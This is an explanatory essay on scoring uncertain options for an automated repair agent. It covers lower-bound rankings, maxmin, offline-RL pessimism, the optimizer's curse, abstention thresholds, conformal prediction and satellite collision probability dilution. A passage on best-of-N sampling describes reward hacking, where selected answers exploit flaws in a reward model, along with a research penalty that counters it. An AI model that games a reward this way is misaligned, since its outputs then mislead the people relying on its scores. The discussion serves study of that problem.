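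[*f* + *z*²/(2*n*) − *z*√((*f*(1 − *f*) + *z*²/(4*n*))/*n*)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. When every trial has succeeded, this simplifies to *n*/(*n* + *z*²), so A scores 2/5.84 = 0.34. B scores 0.83. The formula breaks down for C, which has no observed rate, and Miller's code gives such items a score of 0.

The choice of interval matters a lot for short records. Most introductory courses teach the interval *f* ± *z*√(*f*(1 − *f*)/*n*). For A the quantity under the root is zero, so the interval has no width, its lower bound is 100%, and A still comes first. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this interval on 80,000 simulated sets of right and wrong answers. Even with 100 answers per set, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse on smaller sets. Wilson's interval and the Beta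 interval with a uniform starting assumption performed well on small sets.

Three years later, in *Bayesian Average Ratings*, Miller (2012) called his earlier recommendation a "hack", because nothing in it explained why options should be sorted by the bottom of a 95% interval. He replaced it with a score based on the loss from errors. Suppose that ranking an option too high is *L* times as bad as ranking it too low by the same amount. Let *F* be the probability that the option's true rate is below its score. Raising the score slightly then adds a loss of *L* with probability *F* and removes a loss of 1 with probability 1 − *F*. These balance at the best score, so *LF* = 1 − *F*, which gives *F* = 1/(1 + *L*).

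With Miller's suggested *L* of 5, there is a one-in-six chance that an option's true rate is below its score. A scores 0.55, B 0.86 and C 0.17. C no longer needs a special case, and an agent that considers both kinds of error equally bad can set *L* to 1 and get the median, with hardly any penalty. Miller's version also halves the count of old evidence after a fixed period. Halving the counts in B's whole log once would leave 45 successes in 50 trials and lower B's Wilson bound from 0.83 to 0.79.

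Wilson's bound gives a repair that has failed 100 times out of 100 a score of 0, the same as C, which is untried. This doesn't matter while B is available, but if A and B were both impossible, the score would give the agent no reason to prefer C to the repair that failed every time.

### The worst case over a set of probabilities

To use a Beta distribution, an agent must be able to say how plausible each success rate was at the start. Economists have studied what to do when it can't. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, begin with an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961, in which people bet on Keynes's two urns. One urn holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones, and the other holds 100 in unknown proportions. A correct bet on the colour of a ball wins $100. People often don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer the urn whose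 proportions they know.

No single probability can explain these choices. Someone who would rather bet on black from the known urn must think that black from the unknown urn is less than 50% likely, and their same preference when betting on red means they must think that red from the unknown urn is less than 50% likely too. But the unknown urn contains only black and red balls, so the two probabilities must add up to 100%.

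In Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation, people consider a set *C* of probabilities and score each option by its worst case, which is its lowest expected utility under any probability *P* in *C*. The agent picks the option with the highest minimum, which is why economists call the rule maxmin. If someone thinks the unknown urn holds between 30 and 70 black balls, a bet on either colour is worth $30 in the worst case, against $50 for the known urn. Tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on raises the worst case to $50, because the chance of winning is then one half whatever the urn contains.

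The coin toss illustrates one assumption behind the rule, that mixing two equally good options never makes the agent worse off. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy this and a few more standard assumptions behaves as if they were applying maxmin to some set of probabilities. The proof doesn't specify which set to use, and choosing one is most of the difficulty for a repair agent.

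One way is to score each option by its worst case, the lower end of its Walley interval. With *s* = 1, the worst cases are 0.67 for A, 0.89 for B and 0 for C. If the agent also counts the language model's reply about C, discounted as before for the model's doubtful reliability, the belief in C is 0.38. Since all the remaining uncertainty could resolve against C, 0.38 becomes its worst case, which is still well below A's.

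Maxmin differs from shrinkage in how it treats bets against an option. For a bet that A will fail, the worst case is the top of A's interval, 100%, so the bet scores 0. A's scores for working and for failing therefore add up to only 0.67. Wang requires them to add up to 1 because he assumes that the system has to take one side of the bet, and scores that didn't add up to 1 would expose it to a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. A maxmin agent can avoid that loss by turning both bets down, but only if it is free to do so.

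Here are the scores under each rule. The last column shows how many successes, with no failures, A's log would need before A overtook B.

| Rule | A (2 of 2) | B (90 of 100) | C (no trials) | Successes A needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw success rate | 1.00 | 0.90 | none | 1 |
| NARS expectation, *k* = 1 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Shrinkage, uniform prior | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 8 |
| Worst case, Walley's interval, *s* = 1 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0 | 9 |
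| Miller's score, *L* = 5 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.17 | 12 |
| Wilson lower bound, 95% | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0 | 19 |

Every rule except the first ranks B highest, then A, then C, so an agent using any of these rules would choose B for now. But an agent using the NARS rule would switch to A after A had two more successes, while one using Wilson's bound would switch only after 17 more.

### Why the highest estimate is often an error

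The case for a penalty is clearer when there are many options. Suppose the log also contains 20 other repairs, each tried twice, and each really works half the time. The chance that at least one has a perfect record is 1 − 0.75²⁰, or 99.7%, so an agent that picks the highest success rate will almost certainly pass over B for a repair that works half the time. The agent goes wrong even though none of the 21 estimates is biased, because the highest estimate is usually one that luck has raised, which happens most easily to options with few trials. Under Wilson's bound, none of the 20 can score above 0.34, so the agent picks B.

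*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) analyses this problem in offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns how to act from a fixed log of past actions and can't try new ones. Their method subtracts a penalty Γ from each estimate. Γ must be large enough that, with high probability, every estimate is within its own Γ of the true value.

For a single choice, suppose the agent chooses option *a*, which has the highest penalised score, but option *b* is really the best. If every estimate is within its Γ of the true value, a penalised score never exceeds the true value, so the true value of *a* is at least its penalised score. That score is at least as high as *b*'s, which is at most 2Γ(*b*) below *b*'s true value, because the estimate might be too low by Γ(*b*) and the agent then subtracts another Γ(*b*). The agent therefore loses at most 2Γ(*b*)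 by choosing *a* instead of *b*.

The agent's possible loss depends only on how well the log covers the best repair. The other repairs' penalties don't appear in this result, so the estimates for the 20 barely tested repairs can be wildly wrong without weakening the guarantee. If the best repair has rarely been tried, the guarantee is weak. Jin and colleagues show that no method can avoid this kind of loss entirely, because the log doesn't contain the necessary information.

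Long sequences of actions make the problem worse. To value an action, a learning program adds its immediate reward to the estimated value of the situation it leads to, which is the value of the best-looking action there. An overestimate of one rarely tried action therefore spreads backwards to every action that leads towards it, and the program drifts into parts of the problem that its data hardly cover. A program that could act would soon try the overrated action and correct the estimate. With a fixed log, nothing corrects it. Jin and colleagues subtract the penalty at every step, before the estimate can spread:

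estimated value = estimated reward + estimated value of the next situation − Γ

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with the usual practice when a program can gather its own data, which is to add a bonus for uncertainty so that the program tries unfamiliar actions and learns from them. The top of Wilson's interval works as a score that includes such a bonus. It is 1.00 for A and 0.94 for B. For C it is 1.00, by the same convention that gave C a lower bound of 0. An agent might rank options by the top of the interval if it has a spare server to experiment on, and by the bottom if it has only one chance to fix a live server.

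The penalty usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so four times as many trials halve it. The simplest version assumes that outcomes vary as much as possible, and *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls it overly pessimistic. B's results, for example, vary much less than a coin toss, but a standard bound of this type ignores that and gives B 0.76, compared with 0.83 from Wilson's. It gives A 0.04, which amounts to ignoring both of its trials. Penalties that account for how much the outcomes actually vary are smaller for options like B.

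### The same penalty in Go programs and reward models

Programs that play the board game Go can reward uncertainty and then penalise it within a single turn. While searching possible continuations, the program gives a bonus to moves it has examined little. When time runs out, it can gather no more data and must choose a move. Many programs then play the move they have examined most. The open-source programs Leela Zero and KataGo can instead choose by a lower bound on each move's estimated chance of winning. They would then normally choose a move with a 58% estimate from 5,000 examinations over one with a 60% estimate from 20.

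Developers of language models face a harder version of this problem. They often train a reward model, a second model that predicts how good people would judge an answer to be. In best-of-*N* sampling, the language model writes *N* answers and the software picks the one with the highest predicted reward. A larger *N* makes it more likely that one answer is excellent, but also that one gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the reward model. Beyond some point, increasing *N* makes the chosen answers worse, which researchers call reward hacking. This is the same problem as with the 20 barely tested repairs, except that the reward model has no count of trials to show where its estimates are weak.

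Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, therefore had to build a substitute for the missing count. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. The network predicts badly on unusual answers, so they used the size of its error as the measure of uncertainty. The software then picks the answer with the highest value of reward − λ × uncertainty, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

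They tested the penalty with a small language model on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems. When they ranked answers by reward alone, accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% with 512 answers to choose from. With the penalty, accuracy at 512 was 81.1%. On one problem, the answer the reward model scored highest among 1,000 was a long, confident and wrong solution, which the penalty moved down to 996th place. On another, the penalty raised a short, correct answer from 976th place to first.

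It is less clear that the penalty measures how wrong the reward might be. Yu and colleagues also tried ranking answers by the penalty alone. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, reward alone scored 1.7% with 512 answers, reward with the penalty scored 11.0%, and the penalty alone scored 22.1%. A pure measure of doubt shouldn't be able to pick good answers. The penalty probably could because this model's typical answers were right more often than its strange ones, partly because they followed the required format. It therefore works more like a preference for typical answers than an estimate of the reward's error, and it would miss most mistakes written in the usual format. The small network also had to stay fairly crude. More elaborate versions predicted the reward model's activity better but were worse at flagging unusual answers, presumably because they could predict the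 activity for those too.

Other developers train several reward models and treat disagreement among them as uncertainty. They might average the scores, subtract a multiple of the variance, or take the lowest score. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three come from one formula:

effective reward = −β log E[exp(−*r*/β)]

Here *r* is the uncertain reward, E is the average over its possible values, and β sets the degree of caution. A very large β gives the plain average, and a β close to zero gives the worst case. In between, the formula is roughly the average minus the variance divided by 2β.

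Suppose that three reward models give one answer scores of 8, 8 and 2, and give another answer 5 each. The first answer has the higher average, 6 against 5, but its worst score is 2. With β = 2, the first answer's effective reward is 4.0, so the second answer wins with 5. In this setting, an agent can move between maxmin and the subtracted penalty by changing only β. Hahami and colleagues point out that β also controls how strongly the developers hold the language model close to its starting point during training, so the choice of β isn't entirely free.

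### When to answer and when to abstain

All of these rules still pick a winner, even if every option is poor. An agent that can abstain needs a threshold as well. In the test by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, the penalty for a wrong answer determined the threshold. A designer can also start from a threshold *t* and work out the penalty. If a right answer scores 1 and abstaining scores 0, a wrong answer should score −*t*/(1 − *t*), because answering with confidence *c* is then worth on average

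*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points and abstaining scores 0, the expected score for answering is zero when confidence *c* equals the threshold *t*, and it rises with *c*. Answering therefore scores better on average than abstaining exactly when *c* exceeds *t*. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. Some benchmarks now score models this way.

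C. K. Chow derived this rule in 1957 for machines that read printed characters and could reject any they weren't sure of. In his version, the machine should accept its most probable reading only if the probability is above 1 − r/e, where r and e are how much worse a rejection and an error are than a correct reading. This covers cases where abstaining is worth something. Suppose an immediate fix scores 1, a failed repair scores −3, and calling an engineer, who will certainly fix the server but slowly, scores 0.6. Calling the engineer is 0.4 worse than an immediate fix, and a failed repair is 4 worse. The threshold is 1 − 0.4/4, or 0.9, and the agent should call the engineer even though it has B.

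With a threshold of 0.75 and no engineer, B passes under every rule in the table. C fails on its scores in the table, though it would pass easily if the agent believed the model's "95% sure". A is the awkward one. It passes under the NARS rule, sits exactly on the threshold under shrinkage with a uniform prior, and fails under Wilson's bound. The derivation assumes that *c* is a probability, though, and Wilson's bound isn't one. An agent that compares a lower bound with Chow's threshold is being cautious twice, once for the cost of an error and once for the thin evidence. (Whether the second helping of caution is ever justified is a separate question.)

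Raising the threshold reduces the number of wrong answers, but the system also answers fewer questions, and some of the answers it withholds would have been right. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, measured this trade-off by testing eleven language models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. Before answering, each model listed the facts it would need and rated its confidence in each one. If the average rating fell below a threshold, the model abstained.

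With the threshold at 0.9, the models answered 87.6% of the questions. Wrong answers fell from 13.1% of all questions to 8.9%, but right answers also fell, from 86.9% to about 78.7%, because 69% of the abstentions were on questions that the same model got right when it simply reasoned and answered. The models gave up roughly two right answers for each wrong one they avoided, so the threshold is worth using only if a wrong answer does at least about twice as much harm as a right answer does good.

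A threshold of 0.9 should suit a penalty of 9, and under that penalty abstention raised the average score from −0.31 to about −0.01. But a model that abstained on every question would have scored 0. Şenol warns that the ratings aren't calibrated probabilities, which is why a threshold that was right in theory still produced a score below 0. The ratings also clustered near the top of the scale, so moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 changed very little.

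The trade-off was far better on a second test, in which five of the models answered 300 factual questions in their own words. These questions were harder, and the models got 41.2% of them wrong when they had to answer. With the threshold at 0.9, wrong answers fell to 27.4%, while right answers fell only from 58.8% to about 55.6%. Abstaining tends to lose fewer right answers for each error avoided when a system is often wrong, since there are more errors to avoid. On this test, it raised the overall score even if an error subtracted only a quarter of what a right answer added.

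### Conformal prediction

Chow's rule requires reliable probabilities. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, instead sets its threshold from past cases, so it works with any confidence score, even a badly calibrated one. It produces a set of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability.

Suppose the agent now has to diagnose various faults. Exactly one of the three repairs is right for each fault, and a language model gives each repair a probability of being right. To make its sets contain the right repair at least 90% of the time, the agent follows these steps.

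1. It collects past faults whose right repair is known and which played no part in training the model, say 99 of them.
2. For each past fault, it calculates how badly the model did, as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right repair.
3. It sorts these 99 scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th. (In general, for *n* past cases and an error rate of ε, it takes the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.) Suppose the 90th score is 0.8.
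4. For a new fault, it keeps every repair whose score is 0.8 or lower, which means every repair with a probability of at least 0.2.

If the model gives B 0.60, A 0.25 and C 0.15, the set is B and A. If it gives B 0.90 and the others 0.05 each, the set is just B.

The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. If the new fault is of the same kind as the old ones, the score of its right repair is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible positions among the 99 old scores. In 90 of those positions it is no higher than the 90th-lowest old score, so the right repair gets into the set. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, but a poor model will produce large sets. A set that always contained all three repairs would satisfy the guarantee but would not help the agent choose between them.

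The system can use the size of the set to decide whether to abstain. It acts if one option remains and asks for help if more than one does. Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied this rule to robots that take instructions in ordinary language. In one example, a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one metal and one plastic. A language model proposes several next actions as a multiple-choice list, and the software reads the probability that the model gives to each option's letter. Conformal prediction then removes the unlikely actions. If actions for both bowls remain, the robot asks which one the person means.

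This rule guarantees that the robot and its helper together will choose the right action at least as often as the designer specified, provided the helper always picks correctly from the set. Ren and colleagues tested it in simulation and on real robots, with instructions that were ambiguous about places, quantities or people's preferences. The system met its targets and generally needed less help than the alternatives they tested. Language models were much weaker in 2023, but the method treats the model as a black box, so the same argument applies to today's models.

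However, the guarantee is an average over all faults, so the 10% of failures can all fall on one kind of fault. If one fault in ten is a disk fault, the agent could miss the right repair for every disk fault and still meet its target.

The 90% guarantee also doesn't apply separately to the cases where the agent acts alone, with nobody checking. Suppose that in 100 faults, the set contains a single repair 50 times, and 10 of those repairs are wrong. The other 50 sets all contain the right repair. Then 90% of the sets contain the right repair, as the guarantee requires, but the agent is right only 80% of the time when it acts without asking.

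The guarantee also averages over the sets of past cases that an agent might have collected, so a particular agent's true long-run rate depends on which cases it happened to collect. With only 99 cases, that rate will typically be a few percentage points above or below 90%.

The most serious condition is that new cases must resemble the old ones. After an update to the server's software, the 99 past faults may no longer represent new ones, and the agent could keep producing small sets that indicate high confidence but often omit the right repair. The list of proposed repairs must also include the right one. If the server needs a fourth repair that nobody has proposed, the set might still shrink to B alone, and the agent would run B without asking anyone.

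## When is a penalty for low confidence justified?

An agent that scores repairs by a lower bound does worse whenever the better repair is the one with little evidence behind it. It needs a good reason to accept that loss, and there is a simple argument that it has none when making a single choice.

Suppose a repair D has worked 74 times out of 98. With Laplace's correction, D has a 75% chance of working next time, and so does A, with its 2 successes out of 2. The agent will run one repair, once, and a working server is worth $100, so both repairs are worth $75 on average. To see why the length of the record makes no difference, let *f*(*p*) describe the agent's uncertainty about a repair's success rate *p*, and let *u* be the utility of each outcome. The expected utility is

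∫ [*p* × *u*(fixed) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(broken)] *f*(*p*) d*p* = *m* × *u*(fixed) + (1 − *m*) × *u*(broken)

where *m* is the average of *p*. The spread of *f* has dropped out. The agent already took account of A's short record when it lowered A from 100% to 75%, so a further penalty counts the same doubt twice.

Double counting can lead the agent to choose a worse option. Wilson's lower bound is 0.66 for D and 0.34 for A. A repair that worked 50 times out of 100 would have a lower bound of 0.40, so the agent would choose it over A, even though its chance of success is 50% and A's is 75%.

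The argument assumes a single choice with fixed payoffs. Suppose the agent must instead install one repair on 100 servers at once. It expects 75 working servers either way, but with A there is a one-in-eight chance that fewer than half will work, while with D that is very unlikely. A company that couldn't survive losing half its servers should choose D. Ordinary expected utility also favours D once the payoffs describe the whole fleet, so this example doesn't justify penalising thin evidence in general.

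A better reply is that 75% may simply be the wrong number, especially if the agent noticed A because A had the best record.

### Choosing the highest of many estimates

An agent that picks the option with the highest of several noisy estimates would pass over B for one of 20 barely tested repairs. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option chosen this way will also, on average, be worth less than its estimate. Suppose ten options are all worth 0, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 1.5 on average, but the option the agent picks will be worth 0.

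The effect weakens when the true values differ, since the option with the highest estimate is then often the best one. Smith and Winkler simulated this with three options and later corrected an error in the simulation (Smith and Winkler, 2007). With true values one standard deviation apart, the agent picks the best option 73% of the time, but the average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 reported in the original paper.

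Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the most. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the winning bid averaged $10.01. In other auctions, groups of six or seven bidders lost money while groups of three or four made some profit, as one would expect if the highest of more estimates is further off. In a 1969 sale of Alaskan oil leases, the winning bids came to $900 million and the second-highest to $370 million. (The oil figures are weaker evidence, because they don't show what the leases were worth.)

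The same review points out that if the estimates have different biases, the highest one is probably too high because of bias as well as luck. An agent that asks ten language models about ten untried repairs like C, and runs the repair with the highest stated confidence, will therefore tend to follow the most overconfident model.

Correcting for the optimizer's curse can reverse a choice. Suppose a noisy option has an estimate of 10 with a standard error of 10, and a well-measured option has an estimate of 8 with a standard error of 2. The agent knows from experience that the true values of such options average 0, with a standard deviation of 5. Shrinking the estimates towards 0 leaves 25/(25 + 100), or 20%, of the noisy one and 25/(25 + 4), or 86%, of the well-measured one. The estimates become 2.0 and 6.9, so the agent now chooses the well-measured option.

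If all the estimates had equal errors and the same prior, shrinkage would lower the top estimate without changing the ranking. *Valuing Winners* (2026) therefore separates choosing well from estimating the chosen option's value, and finds that the best correction depends on the aim. Developers of AI systems often need to know that value. *SAGE* (2026) describes a method for improving language-model prompts by repeated testing, which appeared to raise performance by 29.4% in total. The paper warns that this figure is too optimistic because the process kept whichever prompt had looked best. Shrinking each measured gain gives a fairer total.

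### What a correct prior leaves for a penalty to do

Smith and Winkler call their Bayesian correction "disciplined skepticism". If the prior is correct, the agent needs no further scepticism, because each corrected value is the option's expected value given all the data. The agent uses the same data to pick an option, so learning that an option ranked highest gives it no new reason to lower the value.

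An extra penalty can then only make the choice worse. Suppose the well-measured option's estimate were 2 instead of 8. Shrinkage would reduce it to 1.7, slightly below the noisy option's 2.0. If the agent also subtracted one standard deviation of the remaining uncertainty, the well-measured option would score −0.1 and the noisy option −2.5, so the agent would choose the well-measured option despite its lower expected value.

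But a prior can easily be wrong. With the original estimates of 10 and 8, the noisy option ranks first again if the options' true values have a standard deviation above about 19.5 instead of 5, or a mean above about 7.4 instead of 0. An agent that has seen only a few similar options may not know either figure that accurately.

Companies that run thousands of experiments can estimate the prior from their own past results. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, do this at Meta, where teams test changes on random groups of users and launch the changes that look best. In an earlier version, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warned that Bayesian estimates may be especially sensitive to the prior for selected winners. The method therefore adjusts the shrinkage to each experiment. In simulations and on Meta's data, it reduced bias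 more than existing methods, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong.

An unreliable prior gives some support to an extra penalty. The prior will rate some options too high and others too low, and an agent that picks the highest score will tend to pick those rated too high. A penalty is a crude protection against this. The agent can check whether the penalty is too large by comparing the values it predicted for its past choices with the actual results. If the chosen options do about as well as predicted, the agent has no reason to be more cautious.

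### Ellsberg's urn and the refusal of free information

When an agent has no prior it trusts, many economists think caution is reasonable in itself. They call a preference for known odds ambiguity aversion. Besides his two-urn bets, Ellsberg also proposed bets on a single urn that holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportions. Each winning bet pays 10 units of utility.

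| Bet | Chance of winning | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1/3 | 3.3 |
| Red | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Black or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 3.3 |
| Red or yellow | 2/3 | 6.7 |

Ellsberg argued that a rational person might prefer a bet on black to a bet on red, but prefer a bet on "red or yellow" to a bet on "black or yellow". Maxmin gives exactly these choices, but no single assignment of probabilities can, because adding yellow to both bets raises their chances of winning equally and so can't reverse their order.

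The *Introduction to the special issue of Economics and Philosophy on ambiguity aversion* describes a large literature that treats such choices as rational responses to ambiguity. This defence has some force, because if nobody knows how the 80 balls divide, any exact probability for red is invented, and it's odd to demand that an agent bet as though it had evidence for one. Even Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), two prominent critics, concede in *Rejoinder* that the Bayesian method doesn't explain what makes a belief reasonable.

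Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, object that an agent that chooses by worst case can abandon its plan when it learns something. In their example, the agent wins if a ball is yellow. If the ball isn't yellow, the agent finds this out and can then bet on black or red. At the start, it plans to bet on red, because "red or yellow" has a better worst case than "black or yellow". Once it learns that the ball isn't yellow, the chance of black could be anywhere from 1/3 to 1, and the chance of red anywhere from 0 to 2/3. Black now has the better worst case, so the agent switches to black and ends up with "black or yellow", the combination it rejected at the start.

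If the agent paid a small fee to be able to choose later, when it could have had "black or yellow" for free, it is worse off whatever colour comes up. An agent that foresees the switch can protect itself by refusing to find out whether the ball is yellow. Its own worst-case scores imply that it should pay up to 3.3 units to avoid finding out.

Some economists avoid the switch by changing how the agent updates its beliefs. The agent drops every probability that would make it abandon its plan, which here means any probability of red below 1/6 before the draw. Red and black then have equal worst cases, and the agent can keep to red. But its beliefs then depend on its earlier plan as well as on the evidence, which Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider irrational.

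They explain Ellsberg's choices as a sensible habit applied in the wrong place. People often face bets whose odds someone else can manipulate, and they are wise to avoid them. This suggests that a software agent should give the worst case extra weight if the evidence for a repair comes from someone who might gain by misleading the agent, but much less if the evidence is merely scarce. The objection seems serious for agents that look things up between steps, as most AI agents do. It has less force against a lower bound that an agent uses once, to pick from a fixed log.

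### A penalty can stop the agent from learning

Under Wilson's lower bound, A would overtake B after 17 more successes. But an agent that always runs the repair with the highest lower bound will keep running B and never run A, so A's record will stay at 2 out of 2. Under a uniform prior, there is a 29% probability that A is the better repair, in which case the agent will never find out.

Ranking by upper bounds avoids this, because an option has a high upper bound only if it is good or the agent knows little about it. The agent then tries A. If A fails once, its upper bound drops just below B's and the agent goes back to B. If A keeps working, the agent keeps using it.

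Whether trying A is worthwhile depends on how often the fault will recur. Running A instead of B lowers the chance of success by 14 percentage points on average, which is not worthwhile if there is only one server to fix. But if the agent could learn A's true success rate before choosing, its chance of success on each later fault would rise by 1.6 points on average. This gain is the value of information, and it limits how much the agent should give up for tests. Even a simple policy of using A until it first fails and B from then on should beat always using B if the agent expects at least 43 faults.

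The argument against penalties that relies only on the mean doesn't apply here, because there is now more than one decision to make. Thin evidence matters in itself in this case, but as a reason to try A rather than to penalise it.

### Doing nothing also needs a score

Penalties for uncertainty also favour whatever the agent already does, because that has the longest record. Suppose a server has run without a security patch for 365 days and nobody has broken into it. Wilson's lower bound for leaving it unpatched is 0.99. The patch has worked on 10 test servers out of 10, so its lower bound is 0.72. An agent that goes by these scores will never install the patch.

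If attackers published a way to exploit the flaw yesterday, the 365 quiet days are evidence about a situation that has ended. The agent should give them less weight, as a medical panel would for trials on a different kind of patient. Giving them too much weight is harder to notice in many systems because those systems don't score inaction at all. They require strong evidence for an action and treat doing nothing as safe when the evidence falls short.

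### When doubt makes a danger look small

A penalty does the most damage when an agent applies it to the probability of a harm. Suppose one repair wiped the disk in 1 of 5 trials and another in 10 of 100. Wilson's lower bound on the chance of losing the data is 3.6% for the first and 5.5% for the second, so the less tested repair looks safer. A cautious agent should use the upper bounds here, which are 62% and 17%.

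The same thing can happen without an explicit penalty. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) describes a case from spaceflight. When two satellites are about to pass close to each other, operators estimate how far apart they will be. The error in this estimate usually has a normal distribution, and the probability of collision is the share of that distribution in which the satellites are closer than their combined radius. Suppose the combined radius is 5 metres and the estimated miss distance is 25 metres.

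| Standard deviation of the position error | Probability of collision |
|---|---|
| 8 metres | 0.2% |
| 17.5 metres | 1.5% |
| 100 metres | 0.12% |
| 800 metres | 0.002% |

More uncertainty raises the calculated probability of a collision until the error reaches about 17.5 metres. Beyond that, it lowers the probability, because the distribution spreads over so much space that little of it is left inside the collision zone. Engineers call this probability dilution. A low probability means that the tracking data point to a miss when the error is 8 metres, but that they show hardly anything when it is 800 metres.

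When the tracking data are poor, the computed probability of collision stays low even if the best estimate is a direct hit. For that estimate, the probability is 1 − exp(−*R*²/(2*S*²)), where *R* is the combined radius of the satellites and *S* is the standard deviation of the position error. If *S* is ten times *R*, the operator will always compute at least a 99.5% chance that the satellites are safe, whatever the estimated miss distance. Balch and colleagues note that position errors usually run to hundreds of metres, so ratios of *S* to *R* above ten are normal.

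Operators do react to small probabilities, but a low threshold doesn't fully solve the problem. A NASA team treated any collision probability above 0.044% as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculated that, for satellites on course for a head-on collision, this threshold would trigger an alarm 91% of the time when *S* is ten times *R*, and 65% of the time when *S* is twenty times *R*. It would never trigger an alarm when *S* is more than about 34 times *R*, which is 170 metres in this example.

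### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues proved that something similar affects every ordinary probability distribution over a continuous unknown quantity. For any level of belief and any frequency below 100%, say 99% and 95%, there is a false proposition to which the method will assign at least 99% belief in at least 95% of possible data sets.

The proof uses a tiny interval around the true value. If the probability density has an upper limit, a small enough interval will almost always receive less than 1% of the probability. The proposition that the true value lies outside the interval is false, but it then receives more than 99%, because probabilities add up to 1.

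As stated, the theorem is harmless unless the false proposition is one that somebody cares about. If B's true success rate is 89.37%, an agent will be nearly certain that the rate isn't between 89.36% and 89.38%. The agent will be wrong, but nobody would base a decision on that belief. People clearly do care about a proposition like "these satellites will miss each other".

*An exposition of the false confidence theorem* (Carmichael and Williams, 2018) found that the worst cases arise when the quantity of interest is a non-linear combination of several unknowns, such as a ratio. In one example, the true ratio of two averages is 10. Even with 100 measurements for each average, more than 80% of data sets gave a distribution for the ratio with at most 5% of its probability between 6 and 14.

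Balch and colleagues blame the requirement that probabilities add up to 1, because any belief not assigned to "collision" must then go to "safe", even when the data are too poor to justify it. Belief functions can leave that belief unassigned. This isn't enough on its own, so they also require that a method assign a false proposition 99% belief at most 1% of the time, and similarly for other levels. One method that meets this requirement is to draw a region around each satellite that has a 99.9% chance of containing it, and to manoeuvre whenever the two regions overlap. If the tracking errors are normally distributed and unbiased, this keeps the chance of a collision below 0.23%, however poor the data.

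Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, instead blame the problem on combining a vague prior on the satellites' positions with a question about distance. They propose a method that gives well-calibrated answers about distance directly. Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021), in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, accept that this method works for the operator's question but show that it fails for others. For example, if the true distance is 2, it tends to give high confidence to the false claim that the distance is either below 1.5 or above 2.5.

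### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can also keep the rules of probability and blame the prior. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) confirms that the satellite calculation uses a flat prior, which treats every relative position as equally likely. This makes large distances more probable than small ones, because there is far more space 500 metres from a satellite than 5 metres from it. If the other object could be anywhere within a kilometre, a flat prior gives it a 1 in 40,000 chance of being within 5 metres. Noisy data barely change that figure. *The general problem I have with noninformatively-derived Bayesian probabilities* (2015) argues more generally that probabilities from such priors "tend to be too strong".

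In this case, though, the prior may not be far wrong. In *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events*, Hejduk, Snow and Newman compare the satellites to two cars somewhere in a large car park, which are probably not next to each other. If objects are scattered evenly at this scale, the computed probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 0.5% of the encounters given a probability of 0.5% will end in collision. Balch and colleagues ask how often the method will detect a collision that is going to happen. With poor data, the method can be calibrated and still miss every collision, because collisions are a tiny share of all encounters. It is uncertain whether the probabilities are in fact calibrated. In *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, Morris, Hejduk and Newman warn that adding them up may not give the true long-run number of collisions.

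A Bayesian operator who gets a low probability from poor data also has reason to consider tracking the satellites again, since new data could change the decision. Balch and colleagues also recommend this when there is time. The choice is harder when the operator must decide immediately.

NASA's practice is then not to manoeuvre without good evidence of danger. Hejduk and colleagues defend this partly by pointing out that about 95% of the debris that could destroy a satellite is too small to track, so operators already live with the risk. That seems a weak argument, because the risk from untrackable debris is no reason to ignore collisions that operators can avoid. Their stronger argument is that manoeuvres interrupt a satellite's work and can go wrong. Hejduk and Snow (2024), in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, estimated that a version of the overlap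 rule would require about 75 to 250 manoeuvres per spacecraft per year, depending mainly on altitude, compared with about 1 to 8 under NASA's current threshold of 1 in 10,000.

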